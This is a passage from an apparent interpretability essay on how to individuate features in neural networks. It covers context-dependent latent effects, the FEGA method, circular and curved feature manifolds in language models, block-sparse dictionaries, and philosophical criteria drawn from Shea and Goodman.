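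A companion latent for known entities gave a similar result. Che and Li asked the same questions using either an entity's usual name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, or a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the usual name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation at the name from one prompt to the other changed accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the latent's value changed it by −0.2 points. The latent therefore accounted for almost none of the activation's effect on accuracy.

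Very strong steering can also damage the text as a whole. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniform steering towards honesty or compassion made text from Qwen3.6-27B less coherent as the strength increased. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out that too little steering may hardly change behaviour. A researcher who raises the strength until behaviour changes may therefore choose a value outside the feature's natural range. Clamping is a good way to find out what a direction can make a model do, but a criterion for feature identity should rely on effects at natural strengths.

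### The same strength in different contexts

Even at a fixed natural strength, a feature's effect depends on what else is active. The reader from the earlier examples computes y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1). When a₁ is 2 and a₂ is 0, removing a₁ lowers y from 1 to 0. When both are 2, removing a₁ lowers y from 3 to 1.

Here only the size of the effect changes. If we include the second reader, z = ReLU(a₁ − a₂), the direction of the effect changes too. Removing a₁ lowers z from 2 to 0 when a₂ is 0, but leaves z at 0 when a₂ is 2. If y and z are the logits of two tokens, removing a₁ changes (y, z) by (−1, −2) when a₂ is 0 and by (−2, 0) when a₂ is 2.

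Context can also determine whether adding or removing a feature has any effect. Suppose a₁ and a₂ can each be 0 or 1. The reader y then works like "and", because it responds only if both are 1. Adding a₁ does nothing when a₂ is 0, but removing a₁ when both are 1 lowers y from 1 to 0. A reader that computes min(1, a₁ + a₂) works like "or". Adding a₁ alone raises its output to 1, but removing a₁ does nothing if a₂ is 1.

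Che and Li found both patterns when they used directions along which activations for known and unknown entities differ on average, instead of single latents. They matched each question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity and copied the direction's value from one to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the "unknown" value into the known case reproduced 89% of the usual difference in how often the model declined. Copying the "known" value into the unknown case removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. The Llama direction therefore looks more like one input to an "or", and the Gemma direction more like one input to an "and". However, compensation by later layers could also explain why removal did so little in Llama.

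For Gemma's unknown-entity latent, the figures were only 12% and 7%, and neither was clearly different from zero. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that removing one latent can understate its role if other latents carry the same information. Such redundancy could explain the 7% from removing the latent but not the 12% from adding it, because adding one of several sufficient signals should work on its own. A latent that contributes a small part of a larger sum would account for both results.

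Inconsistent steering is probably the clearest practical evidence that context matters. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes work by Tan and colleagues in which the effect of steering on individual inputs depended substantially on spurious biases. For some "anti-steerable" concepts, adding the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

### Comparing a latent's effects across texts

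Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), a method from July 2026, measures how much one latent's effects vary with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduces it and applies it to three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text in which the latent is active, replacing the activation at one layer with the SAE's rebuilt version, and record the logits.
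2. Run the model again with that latent removed from the rebuilt activation.
3. Subtract the first set of logits from the second. This gives a list of changes, with one number for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Repeat this for up to 64 texts. Latents with fewer than eight usable results get no label.
5. Scale every list of changes to the same length, so that only its direction matters, and compare the directions.

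Both runs use the rebuilt activation, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't count as part of the effect. Removing the latent always changes the activation at its own layer along the same line, by an amount that depends on the latent's strength. Any difference in direction between the results must therefore come from later layers.

To decide whether a latent acts in a single direction, FEGA averages the cosine similarity between all pairs of effects and requires at least 0.8. In the example with y and z, the effects (−1, −2) and (−2, 0) have a cosine of about 0.45, so a₁ would fail. The threshold is fairly demanding. If each effect has a shared part and a perpendicular part that differs in each text, the shared part must be twice as long as the perpendicular part to reach 0.8.

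A latent that fails this test may still have regular effects. FEGA also checks whether the effects lie on one line but point both ways, form a few separate clusters, or stay within a subspace of two to eight dimensions. It then looks for an average effect with simple variation around it. FEGA classifies effects spread over many dimensions as diffuse. If the effects fit none of these descriptions, their geometry is undefined.

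The study compares two groups of latents. The value-like group comes from a task about facts. Its latents help to change the country that the model assigns to a city, say from France to Japan for Paris, without changing other facts such as the city's language. The pointer-like group comes from four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt:

- Copying the word that followed an earlier appearance of the same sequence.
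- Giving the label that the prompt has assigned to a pair of trigger words.
- Applying a made-up rule, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
- Translating a word after seeing a few examples.

A latent counted as pointer-like only if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples, spread across nearly all the different prompts. The terms "value" and "pointer" come from programming, where a value is stored information and a pointer indicates where to find it.

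| Latents | Number tested | One direction | Few dimensions | Diffuse | Undefined | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 | 0 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 | 12 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 | 11 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 | 3 |

A Matryoshka SAE trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. The 239 pointer-like cases include a latent once for each task in which it qualifies. Of these cases, 57 come from translation, which also relies on remembered vocabulary.

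Latents that always push the logits in one direction are rare in both groups, at about 1% or less. The effects stay within a few dimensions for 14 to 36% of value-like latents, depending on the SAE, but for only about 1% of pointer-like ones. The study's explanation is that copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise different logits, so a latent that helps with copying can't always have the same effect on the output.

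A latent with irregular effects can still be important. In the task with trigger words, removing nine pointer-like latents of the TopK SAE together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 random choices. None of the nine pointer-like latents acted in a single direction. Five had no defined geometry, three were diffuse, and the effects of one stayed within a few dimensions. The contrast was much weaker for the ReLU SAE's five copying latents, whose removal left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random ones. Removing latents as a group also doesn't show that each of them is necessary.

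The study covers only one layer of one fairly small model, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, and its tasks are much more regular than ordinary text. Nearly half of the value-like latents had too few usable results to be labelled. The cut-offs are also a matter of choice, so a latent with "undefined" effects may still have a substantial shared effect that falls below them.

A latent's effects may look less regular than they are when measured on the logits. FEGA gives every token equal weight, although a change in the logit of a very unlikely word hardly affects what the model writes. The effects might also be more consistent a layer or two after the removal than at the logits. The study suggests repeating the analysis layer by layer to test this.

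### Identical effects and some effect

If activations had to have identical effects to count as the same feature, hardly any latent would be the same feature twice. In the example with y, a₁ = 2 would be one feature when a₂ is 0 and another when a₂ is 2. Each of the nine latents in the trigger-word task would be a different feature in almost every prompt, although together they account for much of the model's behavior in all of them. FEGA requires only that the effects have the same direction, so it ignores differences in size, but it still rules out about 99% of the latents tested.

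Requiring only that a feature have some effect is too weak a test. Even the random sets of latents lowered accuracy in the trigger-word task by about six points on average. At the precision of a computer, almost any change to an activation will alter some logit, so this test would accept nearly every direction as a feature. We also can't use it to determine whether two things that affect the output are the same.

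An intermediate cut-off, such as an average cosine of 0.3, would avoid both extremes but not the underlying problem. A latent that copies words very consistently could still score close to zero, because it affects "apple" in one text and "car" in another. A latent that always slightly raised the logits of a few common words would score higher, even if it did nothing useful.

### Features as rules from contexts to effects

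A better reply is that the feature is a rule that assigns an effect to each context. For a₁ = 2 and the reader y, the rule for removal is:

change in y = 0 if a₂ is −1 or less

change in y = −(a₂ + 1) if a₂ is between −1 and 1

change in y = −2 if a₂ is 1 or more

The same rule gives a change of −1 when a₂ is 0 and −2 when a₂ is 2, so the two changes are no longer evidence of two features. The strict criterion already works this way for whole activations. Two activations must have the same effect as each other in every context, but that shared effect can differ between contexts. To extend the criterion to a single latent, the context has to include the other latents active at the same token, as well as the rest of the text.

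A feature can plausibly play the same role in two contexts but have different effects, just as a program that prints whatever is stored at a certain address may print "apple" today and "car" tomorrow while following the same instruction. Suppose that removing a copying latent changes the logits for "apple" and "car" by (−2, 0) when the model should copy "apple", and by (0, −2) when it should copy "car". The cosine between these effects is 0. If we instead list the effect on the word to be copied first and the effect on the other word second, both become (−2, 0) and the cosine is 1, because the latent affects the word to be copied in the same way each time.

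Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet whose effect seems to depend on context. It is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. They gave the model a function that multiplied 1 by 2 and clamped the latent to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returned the sum of its arguments. This explanation fits a latent for addition better than one that just makes "3" more likely. A stronger test would use other numbers and set the latent to strengths it reaches naturally. If the latent makes the model add the arguments, 4 and 5 should give 9.

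One objection is that having a rule is trivial, because a trained network gives a definite output for every activation and context. Even a random direction has a rule in this sense. If rules can be arbitrarily complex, we can always write one by listing what happened in each text. Causal abstraction has a similar problem, since a sufficiently flexible map could align a network with any algorithm, and the remedy is similar too. The rule should be much shorter than a list of cases and should predict effects in texts that the researcher didn't use to find it.

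The pointer-like latents haven't yet passed that test. A latent that follows the rule "support the word to be copied" would have diffuse effects, but so would a latent that disturbs the output differently in every text. The large drop in accuracy makes the first explanation more likely for the nine latents as a group. To test it for a single latent, researchers could state the rule in advance, describe each effect relative to the word that the prompt calls for, and check whether the effects are consistent in new prompts. They could also run a similar check across tasks, because four of the TopK SAE's five copying latents are also among its nine latents for trigger words. If each of the four follows the same rule in both tasks, there is a good case for calling it the same feature.

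It is also unclear how much of the rule belongs to the latent. A pointer contains an address that changes when it points to something else, but a latent that is active on nearly every copying prompt may be more like the instruction "copy", while other parts of the activation and the later attention layers determine which word to copy. Removing the latent would then lower the logit for "apple" or "car" even if the latent carried no information about either word. The rule describes the combined effect of the latent and the components that read it, so we can't discover the rule from the latent's direction alone.

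The rule also has to include strength, since the effect depends on both the context and how active the latent is. This allows all three treatments of weak activations but leaves the choice between them open. A rule can specify no effect below some strength, an effect that grows steadily, or different effects at low and high strengths. If weak activations of a latent support words about conflict and strong ones support words about nuclear weapons, we can call this one rule with two parts or two features that share a direction. If we called any rule a single feature, every latent would be exactly one feature, whatever it did.

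To count features, we therefore need a reason to divide a rule in some places and not others. Natural candidates are the places where the rule changes form. In the rule for y, these are a₂ = −1 and a₂ = 1, where the neuron becomes active with a₁ present and with a₁ removed, respectively. A real network has thousands of such neurons, so dividing at every change would produce far more pieces than we would want to call features.

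## Continuous ranges: when features form curves and surfaces

Dividing a rule where it changes form doesn't help if the effects change smoothly along the whole range, as they might for dates, colours or the length of a line of text. Networks often represent such quantities along curves rather than straight lines. A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a represented quantity varies continuously. In mathematics, a manifold must look flat when we zoom in far enough, as a small piece of a circle looks like a straight line. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope" in this field, because nobody knows whether real activations meet the strict definition.

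### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle. Monday is (1, 0), Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday is (−0.22, 0.97), and each later day is another 51 degrees round. We can describe these activations in three ways:

- Seven directions, one per day, of which one is active at a time.
- Two coordinates, x and y, which both change from day to day.
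- One angle, which is 0 for Monday and grows by 51 degrees a day.

All three descriptions are exact, so the plane contains seven features, two or one, depending on which we choose.

They lead to different interventions, though. Removing the "Tuesday" direction from Tuesday leaves (0, 0), which is equally far from every day. Removing x leaves (0, 0.78), which points closer to Wednesday than to Tuesday. Removing x from Thursday also leaves a vector that points towards Wednesday, so the same ablation moves Tuesday forward and Thursday back. Adding 51 degrees to the angle always gives the next day, so the angle looks like the best choice if we want features whose changes have consistent effects.

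But that depends on how later neurons use the activation. Suppose the only later neuron computes ReLU(0.22x − 0.97y − 0.5). Its output is about 0.4 for Saturday and Sunday and 0 for the other five days. By the strict criterion, the seven points then form two classes, weekdays and weekends, even though they still lie on a circle.

### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) provided strong evidence that language models use such circles. It also proposed a test for whether several dimensions form a single feature. They fail the test if, after some rotation and shift, they split into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like dog breeds that each have their own direction. A circle doesn't split into independent parts, because knowing a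 point's x-coordinate leaves at most two possible y-coordinates.

To find candidates, they grouped the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by this test. The clusters for days of the week (9th), years of the twentieth century (15th) and months (28th) each formed a circle in the right order. The full shape was closer to a cone, in which distance from the tip gives the strength of the activation and the angle gives the day, month or year.

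The researchers then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B all 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", along with 144 similar questions about months. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the logits towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the model's top answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

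Having this kind of circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it. GPT-2 has one too, but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly.

### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, and only later converting 14 to February. The model does represent the months as a circle, but it doesn't get the answer by moving six steps around the circle from August, as one might expect.

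They used distributed alignment search to locate the step where the model combines the month with the number. At the last token, they could swap either one separately with over 95% accuracy just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, accuracy for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had begun to combine the two. They couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at that position until layers 22 to 25.

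Patching between tasks gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model gave 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produce different numbers in an addition problem. Labeling activations by the final answer would therefore group together activations that have different effects in other contexts.

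The sum lies on circles, but their periods are values such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the computation, and ablating them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Moving the sum around these circles changed the answers as predicted, but only with activations pushed to ten times their normal distance from the centre. By the standard of the last section, this is weaker evidence than the patching, which used activations the model produces by itself.

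This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments on Mistral and Llama 3. The model needs the starting day whether it finds the answer by rotating around the circle or by converting the day to a number, so swapping the day on the circle should change the answer in both cases. A successful intervention can therefore show that the circle carries the day without showing what the model does with the circle's shape.

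*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) shows another limit to what these circles explain. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.3% of 1,074 questions about months, many of which involved large numbers such as 90 months. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights to bring the activations closer to ideal circles, with no reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from training on the answers themselves. But copying the improved circle positions into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%. Copying the activations along the 16 directions in which they had changed most recovered most of the gain, so the training must have changed something important besides the circle positions.

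### Following the curve

Swapping one day for another tests points on a circle but not the path between them. Suppose we move an activation from Monday to Thursday. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), near the centre, and hardly favours any day. The midpoint along the circle is (0.22, 0.97), halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the curved and straight routes in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and replaced the model's activation with 50 points along each route. Probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that weren't neighbours along the straight line. The outputs also strayed less from those the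 model normally produces along the curve (a score of 0.34) than along the straight line (0.93). Months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages gave similar results.

They also searched for activations that would make the probabilities move smoothly from day to day. These activations fit the curve better than a straight line (R² of 0.77 against 0.42), though the fit was much looser for ages (0.47 against 0.24). Both experiments support the claim that the curve matters for the output. But Llama has already computed the answer before layer 28, so the experiments probably concern how the model expresses an answer rather than how it calculates one.

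*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a numerical quantity. The experiment steered a model's predictions from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 300 towards one centred on 700. By the time the centre reached 500, steering in a straight line had made the distribution much too wide, while steering along the curve had kept its width roughly the same.

### Counting the characters in a line

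The most detailed study of a curve in a language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines end in text with a fixed line width. To do this, a model must count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

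The researchers averaged the model's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which form a twisting curve. They had first noticed ten dictionary latents that respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. Usually two or three are active at a time, and all ten together closely reconstruct the whole curve.

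A curve is a good compromise between large activations and many dimensions. Keeping 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line would require very large activations, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts similar and makes more distant ones easy to tell apart.

It also simplifies the comparison with the line width. The model represents the width on a similar curve, and an attention head rotates one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The same rotation works for any width. Several heads with different offsets together estimate the remaining space more precisely.

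To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a text whose current line was 42 characters long. At the last two tokens, in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. The model's prediction of a line break changed to match the new count, even when they altered only the six dimensions. Ablating those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. The substitution is better evidence than clamping a latent far above its range, because each replacement was an average of activations the model produces.

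The number of features again depends on the description:

| What we count | Days on a circle | Characters in a line |
|---|---|---|
| Separate values | 7 | 150 |
| Dimensions of the subspace | 2 | 6 |
| Positions along a curve | 1 | 1 |
| Latents | Depends on the dictionary | 10 in the one studied |

Gurnee and colleagues accept both the latents and the curve as descriptions of the same computation. Latents are easier to discover, because training a dictionary doesn't require knowing what the network counts. But describing the computation with latents turns a simple rotation into many interactions between pieces, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Describing the curve takes more work and is feasible mainly when researchers already know which quantity it represents.

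### What distance along a curve means

The distance between two points on a curve may not reflect how differently the network treats their contents. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives conditions under which distances in activation space do match distances in content. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the distance might be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the year.

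They assume that each value has exactly one direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The set of directions must then have the same overall shape as the set of values. A range of values gives a curve, a cycle gives a loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points.

They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two directions depends only on the distance d between their values:

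cosine = g(d²)

where g(0) = 1 and g falls as d grows. Two vectors of length 1 are √(2 − 2 × cosine) apart. For small d, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) × d apart. Adding up many small steps gives the main theorem:

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path in content

If we treat time as continuous, the factor on our circle is about 0.90 per day, so seven days cover a length of 6.28, the full circumference.

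The theory did fairly well on real activations. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, distances along the curve didn't match the number of years between dates, because recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then tried a logarithmic scale of the time between each year and 2019, when GPT-2 was released. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long on this scale as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after the simpler one had failed, so the high correlation is weaker evidence for the theory than a successful prediction would have been.

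These tests involved no interventions, so they don't show that later layers use the distances. Wurgaft and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by comparing distances along the curve of activations with distances along a matching curve of output probabilities. The correlation was 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 when they used straight-line distances between activations.

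### What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. A small group of latents can span it, so that the same latents are active everywhere on the curve and only their strengths change. Alternatively, separate latents can tile it, each covering one stretch.

For example, suppose the activation has a third number that is 1 whenever a text mentions a day, so that Monday is (1, 0, 1). Three latents pointing towards (2, 0, 1), (−1, 1.73, 1) and (−1, −1.73, 1) can span the circle. Monday is two thirds of the first vector plus a sixth of each of the others. Because an SAE's directions have length 1, the total strength is 2.24 for every day. If seven latents tile the circle instead, one per day, each day needs only one active latent at a strength of 1.41. Tiling requires seven latents in the dictionary rather than three, but fewer are active at once and their total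 strength is lower. Modell and colleagues conjecture that much feature splitting arises in this way.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that each manifold they studied was shared by many overlapping latents, more than its number of dimensions would require. None of the SAEs spanned the manifolds with a compact group of latents or divided them cleanly into separate stretches. On the curve for years, some latents responded to a decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years.

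This is a problem for a criterion that treats two activations as the same feature when they share a latent. On a tiled curve, whether 44 and 46 characters count as the same depends on where the tiles end. Another training run may place the tiles elsewhere and describe the curve just as well, which could explain some of the instability between runs. Steering with one latent can also push the activation off the curve, because the latent points toward one part of the curve and doesn't follow the path to it.

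Researchers can try to reassemble the curve after training by grouping latents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that pointed in similar directions, but latents that span a curve, or that tile distant parts of it, may be nearly perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Besides known manifolds such as colour and temperature, they found one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things interfere with the grouping.

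### Making the subspace the unit

A block-sparse dictionary avoids the reassembly by listing small subspaces instead of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, rebuild an activation as

ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Each block D consists of a few directions, and z lists the coordinates along them. Two of the three designs work like a TopK SAE, but keep the k blocks with the largest norm ‖z‖. Within an active block, each coordinate can take any value, positive or negative.

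In the example with days, one two-dimensional block would be enough. The vector in that block has length 1 for every day, which shows that a day is present, and its coordinates show which one. Rotating the block's axes changes the coordinates but not the length, so the choice of blocks depends on the subspace but not on the axes we use within it.

Fel and colleagues compared block dictionaries with ordinary SAEs by how many bits each needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Block dictionaries need fewer bits mostly because it takes fewer to specify which parts of the dictionary are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, the equivalent choice in an SAE of the same size is 30 latents out of 3,000, which takes about 238 bits. On DINOv3, a vision model, block dictionaries gave shorter descriptions than SAEs at every size they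 tested, with the best results for blocks of two to four dimensions. Blocks with 16 dimensions available used only about three on average.

Researchers had long known that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a family of neurons that each detect curves at certain orientations. SAEs split this family into many narrow latents, whereas a single block covered every orientation. Three circular patterns, which repeat once, twice and three times in a full turn, made up 89% of the block's variation. The pattern that repeats twice accounts for some neurons that respond the same way to a curve and to that curve rotated by 180 degrees.

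### A list of manifolds

Blocks remove one arbitrary choice, since a curve no longer counts as five features or fifty depending on how finely a dictionary tiles it. But the researcher still has to decide how many blocks there are, and usually also how many can be active and how many dimensions each has. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) relaxes the choice of dimensions with a penalty that lets a block use fewer than it has, though it still uses a list of blocks.

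Blocks also share the problems of ordinary dictionaries, in a milder form. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested blocks on artificial data with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones. The best-matching block explained 77% of a feature's variation on average, compared with 36% for the best-matching SAE latent. Some curved features were still split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features, and which ones were split changed with the random seed. Blocks with spare capacity sometimes combined up to three straight features. A new rule for choosing between overlapping blocks raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

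Jerpelea and Ananthram found that ablating blocks in real vision models had the expected kind of effect, but they had to ablate quite a few at once because most features were spread over several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) reports that groups learned by such methods can mix unrelated regions of an image, and proposes using labelled objects to guide the training. That may improve the groups, but it means relying again on a list of concepts chosen by people.

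We also have no neutral way to decide where one manifold ends and another begins. The test that Engels and colleagues proposed would count latitude and longitude as two features if they vary independently. But in texts only about Italy, which runs from north-west to south-east, latitude and longitude would be correlated, and the independent parts would be closer to position along the peninsula and position across it. The test would then find different features in the same surface of the same network because we had chosen different texts.

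Downstream effects could justify dividing the surface one way rather than another, but block dictionaries, like ordinary SAEs, don't use them in training. If only the weekend neuron takes input from the representation of the days, a block will still have two dimensions, even though only the component along one direction affects that neuron.

### A continuum or many close features

The clearest way to distinguish one continuous circle from seven separate features is to look at what happens between the days. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday" and "very early on Monday". The activations for the late phrase lay further towards Tuesday, and those for the early phrase lay further towards Sunday. The model can therefore produce activations between its usual seven clusters, which counts against the view that it only records one of seven days.

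A blend of separate features is still possible, though. Monday and Tuesday at a strength of 0.555 each add up to (0.90, 0.43), which is halfway between them on the circle. The circular shape doesn't rule out separate features either, since compressing them can also produce a circle.

Interventions between known values are more informative if the quantity has values in between. For example, if a model represents character counts continuously, moving its activations to the point halfway between 40 and 50 on the curve should make it behave as if the line had 45 characters. If that point is instead a mixture of two separate features, the model should behave partly as if there were 40 characters and partly as if there were 50. Days of the week don't allow this test because no day lies between Monday and Tuesday. We'd expect a halfway point to split the probability between the two days under either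 kind of representation, so the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found for days are compatible with both.

The result in *The Shape of Beliefs* favours a continuum, because the prediction at 500 was a single narrow peak rather than two peaks at 300 and 700. But if researchers fit a curve through activations for many values, steering may reach an activation that the model already had for 500. A stricter test would leave out every value between, say, 450 and 550 when fitting the curve, then check whether points in the gap have the effects that the curve predicts.

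Another test is whether later weights apply one rule to the whole range. The attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do, using a single rotation to compare every character count with every line width, which is a good reason to call the character count one feature. The case is weaker for months in Llama, because the model converts each month to a number before adding, and a table with twelve separate entries could do that conversion just as well.

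Even when a feature is truly continuous, we can roughly count how many of its values the network can tell apart. Probes for the character count after an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku were typically off by about 5 characters. A single activation therefore hardly distinguishes 42 characters from 43, and the range up to 150 has far fewer than 150 distinguishable steps. The number of steps depends on the error we allow and also on the layer, because attention heads in the second layer sharpen the estimate they receive from the first.

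## Grouping activations without a fixed list

The error we allow determines roughly how many steps a continuous range has, but not where one step ends and the next begins. The strict criterion avoids this question by putting almost every activation in its own class. It seems more sensible to count activations as the same when their effects are close enough.

Suppose a network's output simply equals an activation between 0 and 1, and we count outputs within 0.15 of each other as the same. Then 0 matches 0.1 and 0.1 matches 0.2, but 0 doesn't match 0.2. Identity has to be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. This matching rule isn't transitive, so we can't use it to sort activations into classes.

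Rules that researchers already use have the same flaw. Several of the studies described earlier count latents from two training runs as a match if their directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. Suppose three runs have latents pointing at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The middle latent has a cosine of 0.77 with each of the others, so it matches both. The outer two have a cosine of 0.17, so they don't match each other. We can't tell from this rule whether the three runs found one feature or two.

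We could group all activations connected by a chain of matches, but then 0 and 1 would be in the same class. We could cut the range into bins 0.15 wide, but that would separate 0.14 from 0.16 while keeping 0 and 0.14 together. We could also count two activations as the same only if they match exactly the same others, a rule that the philosopher Nelson Goodman applied to shades of colour. This rule is transitive, but it separates 0 from 0.1, because 0.1 matches 0.2 but 0 does not. If every value between 0 and 1 occurs, it separates every value from every other, just as the strict criterion does.

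Grouping activations by closeness produces separate classes if there are gaps between the activations. For example, if the network only produced values from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1, any two values in the same range would be close enough to match, and values from different ranges would not.

### Clusters

Training might create such gaps. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, proposes that the vehicles in a network's hidden layers (those between input and output) are clusters of activations. To find them, a researcher records the activation for every training input that the network classifies correctly, then groups the activations that lie close together compared with the rest.

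Shea's standard example is NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to turn written English into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Its developers paired each hidden activation with its nearest neighbour, then paired the pairs, and so on until they had a tree. The tree's broadest division separated vowels from consonants, although the network's task was only to identify individual phonemes.

Shea argues for clusters from four requirements. A good way of dividing up activations should

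- leave out the details of particular activations and weights;
- capture something about the mechanism by which the network performs its task;
- apply to other networks trained on the same task;
- help to explain how the network gives correct answers on new inputs.

Clusters can help explain how a network generalizes to inputs it has never seen. A new input can produce an activation inside an existing cluster, and later layers then process it much as they processed the training inputs there. If the inputs in that cluster share a property that matters for the task, such as being vowels, the network's answer is likely to be right.

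The proposal has a modest and a radical version. In the modest version, the centres of the clusters are the basic vehicles and every other activation is a mixture of them. In the radical version, all activations in a cluster count as the same, much as a computer treats every voltage up to about 1.4 volts as 0 and every higher voltage as 1. We can test the radical version by replacing an activation with the centre of its cluster and checking whether later layers do anything importantly different. Shea concedes that they sometimes will, and that we then need a finer division for some purposes.

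It is less clear that networks have well-separated clusters. A tree like NETtalk's yields groups even when there are no gaps in the data, and the number of groups depends on where we cut it. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to sort colours into five categories and plotted their hidden activations. The categories occupied different regions, but the points tended towards the edges and corners of the space, and the gaps between some neighbouring groups were small. Shea accepts that clusters can have vague boundaries. Vague boundaries are tolerable if we only want to explain typical cases, but a criterion of identity must also handle activations near a boundary.

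Azhar, whose work Townsend discusses, draws exact boundaries by using the network's answers. Suppose the output is tanh(2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3), where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and the sign of the output determines which of two answers the network gives. The line 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0 divides the activations into two regions. Having the same answer is transitive, so these are real classes, but they are very coarse. The activations (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same answer, with outputs of 0.29 and almost 1, while (0, 0) and (0, −0.2) give different answers, with outputs of 0.29 and −0.29. This method also couldn't identify an intermediate category like NETtalk's vowels, because "vowel" isn't one of the possible answers.

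### When a continuous range has distinct characters

Goodman worked out what a system of symbols needs if its symbols are to be clearly distinct. In *Languages of Art* (1968), he asks what makes something a notation, as a musical score is and a painting isn't. A character, such as the letter A, is a class of marks that we can exchange for one another. Goodman sets two conditions on the marks, and three more on what the characters stand for. The two for marks are:

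- Disjointness: no mark belongs to more than one character.
- Finite differentiation: for any two characters, and any mark that doesn't belong to both, it is possible in principle to rule out at least one of them.

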